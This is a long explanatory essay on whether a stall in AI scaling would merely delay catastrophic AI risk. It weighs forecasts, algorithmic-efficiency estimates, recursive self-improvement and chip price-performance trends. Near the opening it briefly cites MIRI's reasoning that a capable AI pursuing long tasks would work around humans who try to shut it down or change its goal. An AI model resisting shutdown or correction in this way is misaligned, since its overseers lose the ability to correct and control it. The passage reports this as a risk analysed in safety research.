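# Would a Stall in AI Scaling Only Postpone Catastrophic Risk?

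## What does the argument say, and what would count as a stall?

In AI, scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power on more data. It has driven most of the field's progress for over a decade, and many people fear an AI catastrophe because they expect scaling to continue. Others expect it to stop because the money, chips or data will run out, or because further scaling will stop producing gains. Some of them conclude that the danger will then pass. The standard reply from AI safety researchers is that a stall would delay dangerous AI but not prevent it.

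"Dangerous AI" is shorthand for AI capable enough that its misuse, or losing control of it, could cause a global catastrophe. Misuse means that a person, group or state deliberately uses a capable system to do harm, such as designing a pathogen or attacking power and payment networks. Loss of control means that an AI pursues something its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. *The Problem*, published by the longtime AI risk research nonprofit MIRI, gives the usual reasoning. A system that can finish long and difficult tasks has to keep working around obstacles, including humans who try to shut it down or change its goal. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 percent if governments do not intervene. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom the same document quotes, has called 10 percent within twenty years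 a reasonable number, and on another occasion said he thought the risk was above 50 percent.

### The inputs to AI progress

A current AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model does well at some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. The most capable systems at a given time make up the frontier. Most of them are large language models (LLMs), built on the transformer, a network design from 2017. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, reports that since 2010 the number of parameters in frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year, their training data 2.6-fold and their training compute more than fourfold.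 At that rate, compute grows by an order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) in under twenty months.

Developers kept paying for this growth because of scaling laws, the finding that performance improves predictably as parameters, data and compute increase. Hobbs and colleagues stress that these laws are trends in past data and do not guarantee useful gains from the next round of scaling. The laws predict a model's error on its training objective, but nobody has a reliable way to tell from that error what the model will be able to do.

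Compute is only part of the story, because methods improve as well. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys, and effective compute is the product of the two. Training compute, in turn, is roughly what a developer spends on hardware multiplied by price-performance, the computing performance that a dollar buys after inflation. So, approximately:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

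Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If training compute stops growing but efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, effective compute still triples every year, and a gain that used to take one year takes about two years and three months. But efficiency might not keep improving that fast. Researchers find better methods partly by testing ideas, which takes computing power beyond what final training runs use. A stall that also limited this experiment compute could slow algorithmic progress too.

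### The argument and its three readings

The view under attack turns up often in commentary. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, for example, described a "collective waking up" among AI "doomers", as people who expect catastrophe are often called, and traced it largely to a growing consensus that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was not all that great. Against this, the case for mere postponement runs as follows:

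1. Knowledge already gained survives a stall. Published methods and trained engineers remain, and so do open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify.
2. Algorithms keep improving, so the same compute buys more capability.
3. Chips get cheaper, so the same budget buys more compute.
4. The motives to build remain: profit, military advantage, scientific ambition.
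5. Therefore dangerous AI still arrives, only later.

The first four premises imply that effective compute keeps rising, or at least that people keep trying, but the fifth also requires assuming that the effort reaches dangerous AI and that nobody stops it first. The usual support for the first half of that assumption is the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, argues in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that it will eventually be possible to run brain-like algorithms on computer chips. If he is right, machines of human ability can exist, but his argument does not establish when they will. Fusion power shows that the wait can be very long even when the knowledge survives and the motives stay strong. Physicists have long understood the reaction and the prize is enormous, but engineers have been predicting it within about twenty years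 for the past fifty.

People who make the argument also mean different things by it. Let *p(t)* be the probability that dangerous AI first arrives in year *t*, and *r(t)* the probability that a catastrophe follows if it arrives then. The total risk is the sum of *p(t)* × *r(t)* over all future years, and a stall shifts the probability in *p* towards later years.

On the most modest reading, the argument claims only that a stall does not bring that sum to zero. Refuting this would require showing that every path to dangerous AI will stay closed for good. The relevant evidence concerns permanent barriers, such as a physical limit, a lasting and enforced ban, or the loss of the necessary knowledge.

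On a much bolder reading, a stall leaves the total risk unchanged. This requires that dangerous AI remain as likely to arrive eventually as it was before, and that *r* be about the same in every year. Suppose eventual arrival is 90 percent likely with or without a stall, and *r* is one in five. The total risk is then 18 percent. If fifteen extra years of preparation halved *r*, the total would fall to 9 percent even though dangerous AI was just as likely to arrive. The total depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that dangerous AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, and on anything that makes a later arrival safer or more dangerous, such as progress in safety research, the state of law, and the number of actors who can build it by then. MIRI forecasts extinction if superintelligence is built with "anything like the field's current technical understanding", which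 leaves room for a later arrival to go better.

The remaining reading is only about time, and holds that a stall would cause just a short delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander expects that if scaling hits a wall, the labs will spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and then scaling will resume. The relevant evidence is measured growth rates for algorithms and chips, along with forecasting models that convert those rates into years. The length of the delay doesn't settle whether the total risk changes. Forty years would leave the total unchanged if nobody used them, while three years could lower it a good deal if researchers finished a working safety method in that time.

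### Constantin and Byrnes

The best-known version of the dispute dates from April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Why I am not an AI doomer*, the blogger Sarah Constantin agreed with nearly everything pessimists believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general reasoning ability of a person. She accepted that AGI is possible in principle, that by default it "kills us all", and that ensuring it values human life is technically difficult and perhaps impossible. But she expected AGI that acts as an agent to be more than ten years away, because she doubted that LLMs and the other main research directions would produce adequate models of the world, causal reasoning, or goals that stay fixed when a system's picture of the world changes.

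Byrnes replied that Constantin should have picked a different title. He shares her doubts about LLMs and calls himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who thinks these models will level off before they transform the world. But he does not see why a plateau should make anyone more confident that the AI that eventually does transform the world will go well. He also thinks a plateau gives little certainty about when that AI will arrive, because the field looked very different ten or twenty years ago, and another ten or twenty years is plenty of time to invent, refine and scale techniques that do not yet exist. A commenter on Constantin's essay similarly wrote that anyone who thinks alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is very hard and AGI is a long way off should still be very worried.

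This is hard to fault as a reply to "later means safe", but it leaves out Constantin's reason for thinking that the world would be less dangerous if LLMs fell short. If scaling could not deliver AGI, she argued, the missing advance would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to work outside the mainstream for years, a far smaller group than the engineers who make incremental progress on neural networks. Such people tend to publish their ideas, and it might be possible to talk them out of it. Her argument implies a lower hazard rate, because fewer people trying means a lower chance each year, which persuasion could perhaps push close to zero.

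In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin writes that she no longer stands by her 2023 essay as written. She had assumed that working outside the prevailing approach was career suicide and that nobody would fund it. Then investors backed AI-trained robots that she had thought made no business sense, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, co-founded an AGI company. She now thinks that being "too hard", "too expensive" or "too weird" won't permanently block something lucrative enough, unless someone prohibits it by force. She expects the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later, but she no longer takes for granted that they would be lethal and says she doesn't know what to think about that.

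Byrnes thinks researchers are making slow but steady progress on getting ready for transformative AI and would much rather it came later, so he does not hold the bold reading on which total risk stays the same. He guesses that restraints on scaling would push effort into better algorithms, which he regards as the real path to danger because he thinks a different, brain-like kind of AI will become dangerous first. When a critic pointed out that AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed, have lasted for decades, Byrnes agreed that nothing guarantees against another one but answered that a guarantee is "the wrong threshold" for taking a risk seriously.

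Much the same conversation keeps happening. After the Deep Dish blogger announced that he was no longer a doomer, his readers told him that he still was one, just with longer timelines. He half agrees in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. He still holds that AGI will be a completely different kind of thing from an LLM, but he concedes that an AGI able to think extremely fast would have a big advantage over people, and admits that he cannot conclusively prove it would be no worse than a human psychopath.

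### MIRI's note on timing

MIRI, the nonprofit that wrote *The Problem*, also published the fullest institutional statement of the argument, *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* It concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that substantially surpasses humans across the board. MIRI would not be surprised to see ASI in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. It offers no formal method for these numbers and doubts that one exists.

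In the note, MIRI does not promise that scaling will work. It says nothing in theory or observation rules out that LLMs hit a wall and researchers struggle to find something better, and there could be another AI winter like that of the late 1980s and 1990s. MIRI still expects ASI because tens of thousands of researchers and engineers are following what they take to be "a trail of gold" and will not suddenly give up. If scaling today's designs fails, MIRI says, the companies would "try harder on other algorithms". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, guesses that zero to two more innovations as important as the transformer would be enough.

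This answer works well if more compute stops producing better models but the money and researchers stay. It works less well for a financial collapse, which would remove the funding that keeps those researchers searching. It also relies heavily on premise 4 and includes little on how fast algorithms or chips would improve during a decade of low funding. MIRI's twenty-year outer bound is best read as a considered judgement, which is how the note presents it.

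### Kinds of stall

A stall is a period of years in which one or more inputs to AI progress stop growing. Much of the disagreement over whether a stall would matter arises because people have different inputs in mind.

Flat spending is the mildest kind of stall. Budgets stop rising, but each year's money buys better chips, so training compute keeps growing as fast as hardware improves per dollar, while algorithms also improve. One commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, writing around the end of 2025, expected this to happen in the normal course of events. Training compute would grow quickly until about 2029 to 2031, reach 200 to 400 times the level used for the models available when the comment was written, and then grow little faster than hardware improves per dollar. The commenter thought a burst bubble might cut the total by as much as a factor of three. This projection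 rests on assumptions about data centres and revenue that could easily fail, but it shows that an investment crash need not halt growth in compute. The post itself predicts that a crash would leave more time to prepare for AGI, but would also make funders and journalists lose interest in AI safety.

With flat compute, the total stops growing, perhaps because chip factories cannot expand or because a law caps training runs. Effective compute then rises only through better algorithms. A cut in compute is more severe, because a war, embargo or treaty shrinks the stock in use. At the illustrative threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, making up for a tenfold cut would take about two years, or longer if having less compute for experiments slowed algorithmic progress. Such restraints can also create a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates without being used by the best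 methods, so progress jumps when the restraint ends.

In the last case, no input stalls, but growing compute stops yielding the capabilities that matter. In a note added to his essay in June 2026, Byrnes regretted using the word "plateau" for this. He points out that chess engines are still improving, with each version of the program Stockfish easily beating the one before, yet they are still not going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that turn out to be essential. A shortage of training text could produce a similar pattern, with compute growing while the data does not. Cheaper chips help little here, so the argument has to rest on premises 1 and 4 and on the possibility that somebody finds a new method.

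Official scenarios define a stall by its outcome instead. In "Progress Stalls", a scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, the abilities of the most advanced systems stay roughly where they are until 2030, while existing AI keeps spreading through the economy. They measure ability partly by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In this scenario, the time horizon stays in the range of hours. Using evidence up to October 2025, they judged that they could not rule out stalled, slower, continued or accelerating progress, and they attached no probabilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a comparable scenario, "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less. Both sets of scenarios end in 2030, so they don't cover whether a danger delayed by a stall would return in 2035 or 2045.

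Hobbs and colleagues saw rapid progress rather than a stall up to October 2025, with AI systems going from slightly better than chance in 2023 to outperforming human experts on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. The commenter who foresaw slower growth after about 2030 noted that developers had more training compute than in 2024, and would in 2026 as well. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that LLMs were still improving with scale, and argued that the leading labs would not risk a new approach while that continued.

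## Do algorithms keep improving when computing power stops growing?

The second premise of the argument that a stall would only postpone the risk is that better methods would keep getting more out of the same compute. The earlier illustration assumed this, with efficiency still tripling every year after training compute stopped growing. That pace would continue only if researchers found improvements just as quickly without more compute for experiments, and most of the evidence suggests they would not.

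### How fast has algorithmic efficiency risen?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. The estimate covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

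Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI models comes from extra compute and credit the rest to better methods. The answer depends on which models they compare and what they hold fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency across all of training, not just pretraining, rises about 3.5x a year. For the same quantity, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also reports an estimate of 10x, taken from *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI researchers had earlier used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability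 and difficulty. They found faster growth in efficiency than earlier work had, but their result was broadly consistent with it.

At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held the data and model size fixed and found that efficiency improved only about 1.6x a year. Of these figures, this one is the closest to what we would see with flat compute, because neither the model nor its training data can grow much if training compute doesn't. Over ten years, improving 3x a year multiplies efficiency by about 59,000, while improving 1.6x a year multiplies it by about 110. Even the lower rate comes from a period when researchers had growing compute for experiments.

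MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16x to 60x a year. That is how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls, which bears more on who could build a dangerous system than on how fast the most capable models improve.

### Cheap to find, expensive to use

Developers can't tell which ideas will work without training models to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments. If that compute budget stops growing, researchers can run roughly as many tests each year as the year before, while the easy ideas run out.

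Some ideas also help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with experiments on small language models. The researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older version (the optimizer, say, or the way the model keeps track of word order) and measured how much more compute the older version needed to do equally well. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, and with the transformer included, they gave a 7.9x gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network that transformers replaced. That is less than the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

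The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The team extrapolated these curves to 2023 compute budgets and estimated an advantage of 352x. A second advance, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data, added another 3.7x at that scale. The remaining advances added 2.6x. The two scale-dependent advances therefore made up 88 percent of the gain the team could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. If this is right, much of what earlier researchers recorded as better algorithms was growth in compute counted a second time, and those gains would end when compute stopped growing.

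This depends on a long extrapolation from small models. It also explains only part of the record, since the reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold and the estimate it set out to explain is 6.5 times larger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for the same effect by fitting versions of their model in which the scaling laws improved over time, and they found the improvement negligible. Training the networks side by side is better evidence than fitting curves to other people's published results, but only at the sizes Gundlach's team trained. Their account also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite another estimate that treats the move to such models as equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute, although the models cost much more to run.

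Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked how much compute researchers use to make a discovery. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. A quarter took almost no calculation because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still require many chips at once. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and about half under a separate cap of eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

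These estimates understate the computing power inventors used because they leave out failed experiments and often the later work of checking that an idea still holds up in a large model. They also count every innovation equally, regardless of its value. Among innovations that required nontrivial computation, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5x a year. If hardware use also keeps growing at its past rate, the median innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s.

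Barnett's and Gundlach's findings are more compatible than they seem. The original transformer, which is on Barnett's list, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was also by far the most valuable advance they examined, worth about 77x at 2017 compute levels and 352x at 2023 levels. Inventing it took little compute, but much of the benefit came only when developers trained much larger versions. If compute stopped growing, the leading developers would still have far more hardware than Barnett's caps allow, so they would probably keep finding good ideas. But they would lose the extra gain that growing compute used to add to ideas they already had.

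Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which a better algorithm helps only as far as there is training compute to exploit it. If compute stayed flat, capability would then stop rising, however good the algorithms became. But they also give a reason to doubt this, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. A lab that expected no more compute would have good reason to look for methods that suit the compute it has, as academic labs already do to some extent. In support of this, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which they credit to better algorithms. That is about 2.5x a year for a fixed target, though the people working towards it had tools from a field whose compute was growing fast.

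### The law of idea production

Economists have a standard equation for research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI as follows:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising, *E* is experiment compute, and *k* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) governs how well extra experiments turn into progress. At λ = 1, twice the compute gives twice the progress, and at lower values some of the additional experiments duplicate each other. The exponent β (beta) governs how much harder ideas get to find as the field advances. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

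growth of A = k · E^λ / A^β

With β above zero, every gain in efficiency makes the next percentage gain harder, unless experiment compute rises to make up for it. Growth can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of *E* and the bottom at β times the growth rate of *A*, so efficiency settles at

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

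If the growth rate of experiment compute halves, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually halves too. Several forecasts of AI progress rely on this relationship. If experiment compute stops growing, efficiency growth falls towards zero.

The path towards zero can be worked out exactly. With *E* flat, k·E^λ is just a number, so dA/dt is that number times A^(1−β). Multiplying both sides by β·A^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^β and the right side into a constant. So A^β rises in a straight line. Let *A0* be efficiency when the stall begins and *g* its growth rate at that moment. Then

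A(t) = A0 · (1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

If efficiency is growing 3x a year when the stall begins, then *g*, the continuous growth rate in the formula, is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The table shows the results for three values of β.

| β | Efficiency after ten flat years | Gain in the eleventh year | Years to the first tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42x | 18% | 4 |
| 1 | 12x | 9% | 8 |
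| 2 | 5x | 5% | 45 |
| Trend continues (no stall) | 59,000x | 200% | 2 |

Progress never stops, but it slows sharply, mostly early in the stall. In the middle case, effective compute grows twelvefold over ten years of flat compute. Before the stall, at the illustrative growth rates used earlier, the same gain took one year. Progress is much slower here than in the section's opening illustration, entirely because the rate of algorithmic progress now depends on compute. Starting from Gundlach's 1.6x a year instead of 3x would cut the ten-year gain in the middle case to less than 6x.

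The value of β is uncertain because the data mostly constrain the ratio λ/β, not λ or β separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of this ratio from computer chess, computer vision and language models, and the central estimates lie between about 0.8 and 4. Since λ is at most 1, a ratio of at least 0.8 means that β is at most 1.25, which makes the first two rows of the table more plausible than the third. However, the ranges around some of those estimates go as low as 0.4, which would allow a β of 2.

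### Could more researchers make up for the missing compute?

So far the law has included only experiment compute as an input to research. Whitfill and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately, and they also give a version in which *E* becomes E^(1−α) · L^α, where *L* is the number of researchers and α is their weight. With compute flat, efficiency then keeps growing at (λ/β) × α × the growth rate of *L*. If λ/β = 1, α is one third and the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency grows about 26 percent a year. One third is roughly the share of model development costs that went to researchers' pay in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This growth is much faster than in the late years of the table, but ten years of doubling would multiply the workforce about a thousandfold.

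This version also assumes that people and compute can replace one another fairly easily. To test this, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. Above 1 the two inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Over that time compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the firms bought far more of it per employee.

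Taken at face value, this means compute and labour are strong substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, based on the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best AI models. Those AI models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The second model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, hiring more researchers without running more large experiments would add nothing.

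The data aren't enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI and assumed that in every year, every firm spent a third as much on research as on training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 took nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The second model also implies a smaller slowdown during a stall than it first appears to. If training runs stop growing, so does the compute needed for a full-size test, so a lab with a flat research budget could run as many of these tests as before.

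### AI systems as the researchers

The main way to overcome the slowdown is for AI to do the research. Better algorithms then let the same chips do more or better research, which leads to still better algorithms. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it were strong enough, progress would speed up even with no new compute or staff.

What it takes for progress to accelerate depends on how easily labour substitutes for compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not pin down. They show that if AI matches human researchers and substitution is easy, progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, and a λ/β ratio above 1 is well within the published range. If labour and compute are complements, the growing number of AI researchers soon have too few experiments to work with. Acceleration would then require β below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which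 Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Cunningham and colleagues, economists led from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried in September 2026 to work out whether the loop now sustains itself. It does if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, λ/β, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a gain in efficiency raises capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold gain, or 15 points for a tenfold one. The third is how much each extra index point raises research effort. Given the first two estimates, it has to be at least about 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself.

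Cunningham and colleagues had only a rough guess for the third number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI sped up engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. They conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, although it appears to be getting stronger.

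Their estimate could be too high or too low. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and speeding up engineers raises research output by a smaller factor, because research needs more than labour. Both of these put the true return below 9 percent. But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the return over that stretch would be about 15 percent.

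Even a loop too weak to sustain itself would make efficiency rise faster during a stall. On these figures the loop has a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the break-even point. With λ/β = 1, this shrinks β to 44 percent of its value. In the middle case of the table, ten years of flat computing power would then raise efficiency about 55-fold instead of 12-fold. That is still far below the 59,000-fold trend, and the 55-fold figure is too high if the engineers overstated their speed-up.

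Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from AI developers, and Cunningham and colleagues report several of their figures. Anthropic found that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the models it released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures are measures of activity and selected comparisons, and none can easily be converted into an estimate of research progress.

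Outside measurements are more modest. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x, and an influential study a year earlier had found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that represented very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier.

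In its most direct test, METR gave AI agents a real optimization problem, speeding up the training of a small language model, and tracked their progress as they spent more on compute. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The agents seem to find the easy improvements and then stall.

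A burst of this kind can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each using half the compute, and that AI makes the first far more efficient but can't help with the second. Even if the first step ends up using no compute, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new model designs, which take large training runs to test. Gundlach attributes most of the historical gain to a new design.

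A month later, Tadepalli reached a less certain answer with a model that splits AI's contribution in two: the share of research tasks that AI can do, which he infers from the growth of time horizons, and how much useful work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency does, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and if only the share of tasks does, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. He estimates that the share is growing at 3.45 times the required rate, but that efficiency is improving at only 1.07 times the required rate, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, progress accelerated without new compute in 49 percent of the draws, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts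 for 45 percent of the variation in the outcome, more than everything else together.

The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today, while Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if recent trends continue. But Tadepalli leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which is the most important constraint in a stall. When the stock of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows how quickly a developer may shift its chips towards AI labour when it finds that labour useful, though OpenAI was also adding compute at the time, so it had to give up less than it would in a stall.

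A stall that began today would probably slow algorithmic progress a great deal, but it might not do so permanently. In the middle case of the table, ten years without compute growth add about 16 points to the capabilities index, without any help from AI researchers. That equals the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Between those models, AI went from being of doubtful use to engineers to quadrupling their output, by their own account. If another 16 points or so raised the return from 9 to 15 percent a point, the loop would begin to sustain itself partway through the stall without new compute, provided that the shortage of experiments didn't hold it back.

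## How much cheaper can AI computing still become?

The ten-year figures above are for a case where computing power stays flat. If only spending stays flat, computing power can keep growing as long as chips get cheaper, which is the third premise of the argument. How much that premise supports the argument depends on how fast price-performance improves and whether it would keep improving during a stall.

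### The measured trend

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023 (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), a doubling every 1.7 years. For 24 kinds of chip, it multiplied the number sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the chip's peak performance, then divided the total by what buyers had paid, in 2025 dollars. It measured performance in bit-operations, which are calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number. A chip doesn't score higher by doing twice as many calculations on numbers half as long.

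Most of the improvement came after mid-2024. Until then price-performance rose only 6 percent a year, and it then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A trend line through three years that include one such change is fragile. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or only about 40 percent a year. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is again about 49 percent a year.

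These figures come from the chips' specifications. The share of a chip's peak performance that a developer gets depends on the software, the model and how quickly data reach the chip, so real gains can be larger or smaller than the specifications imply. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports that Blackwell chips running leading models produce 30 times as many tokens per second as the H100's generation did a year earlier (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). That increase is far larger than the specifications alone would suggest, and it includes a year of software improvements.

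Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for themselves, so Epoch AI prices those at what the two companies pay their manufacturers. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but no outside buyer would get that deal. The prices also cover only the chip, whereas an older Epoch AI series added each chip's share of the server around it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart of the same trend, also omits electricity, cooling and buildings.

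Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT found a similar rate by a different method in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). They collected the specifications of 102 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on) that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025, but could find launch prices for only about two-thirds of them. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar for calculations with 16-bit numbers rose 41 percent a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 45 percent.

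Both rates are far below the 138 percent a year of "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive. It is based on a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024. But that figure compares 16-bit calculations on the older chip with 4-bit calculations on the newer one, and includes a doubling that is available only when at least half the numbers are zeros. Measured in bit-operations and without the doubling, the gain is about 130-fold. This is also a gain per chip, so it doesn't account for rising prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices rose about 15 percent a year, which reduced a 62 percent annual gain in performance to 41 percent per dollar.

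Even the 41 percent includes a one-time gain from the switch to 16-bit calculations. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the MIT team used 32-bit performance for the older ones. Performance per dollar in 32-bit calculations alone rose 31 percent a year.

### Where the gains came from

How long such rates can last depends on their sources. The speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs AI models rose 5,000-fold in the twelve years to 2024. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), gives rough estimates of the factors behind this rise in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Academies.

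| Source | Gain per chip |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 16x to 32x |
| Instructions that do many calculations at once | 12.5x |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5x to 3x |
| Skipping calculations with zeros (sparsity) | 2x |
| Larger chips | 2x |

The first two sources account for about 70 percent of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and smaller transistors for only about an eighth. The first two are also the closest to running out.

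Numbers can't keep getting shorter, because only two halvings separate 4 bits from a single bit, and each one reduces accuracy. Epoch AI's measure leaves out most of the gain from shorter numbers by design, but still includes some. A chip usually does twice as many calculations with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, which leaves its bit-operations unchanged. Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300, does 3.1 times as many, so its score is about 50% higher in 4-bit work than in 8-bit work. Epoch AI's 200-fold comparison with the P100 fits the 4-bit score much better. Developers who need 8-bit numbers, as many still do for training, get noticeably less from the newest chips than the trend suggests.

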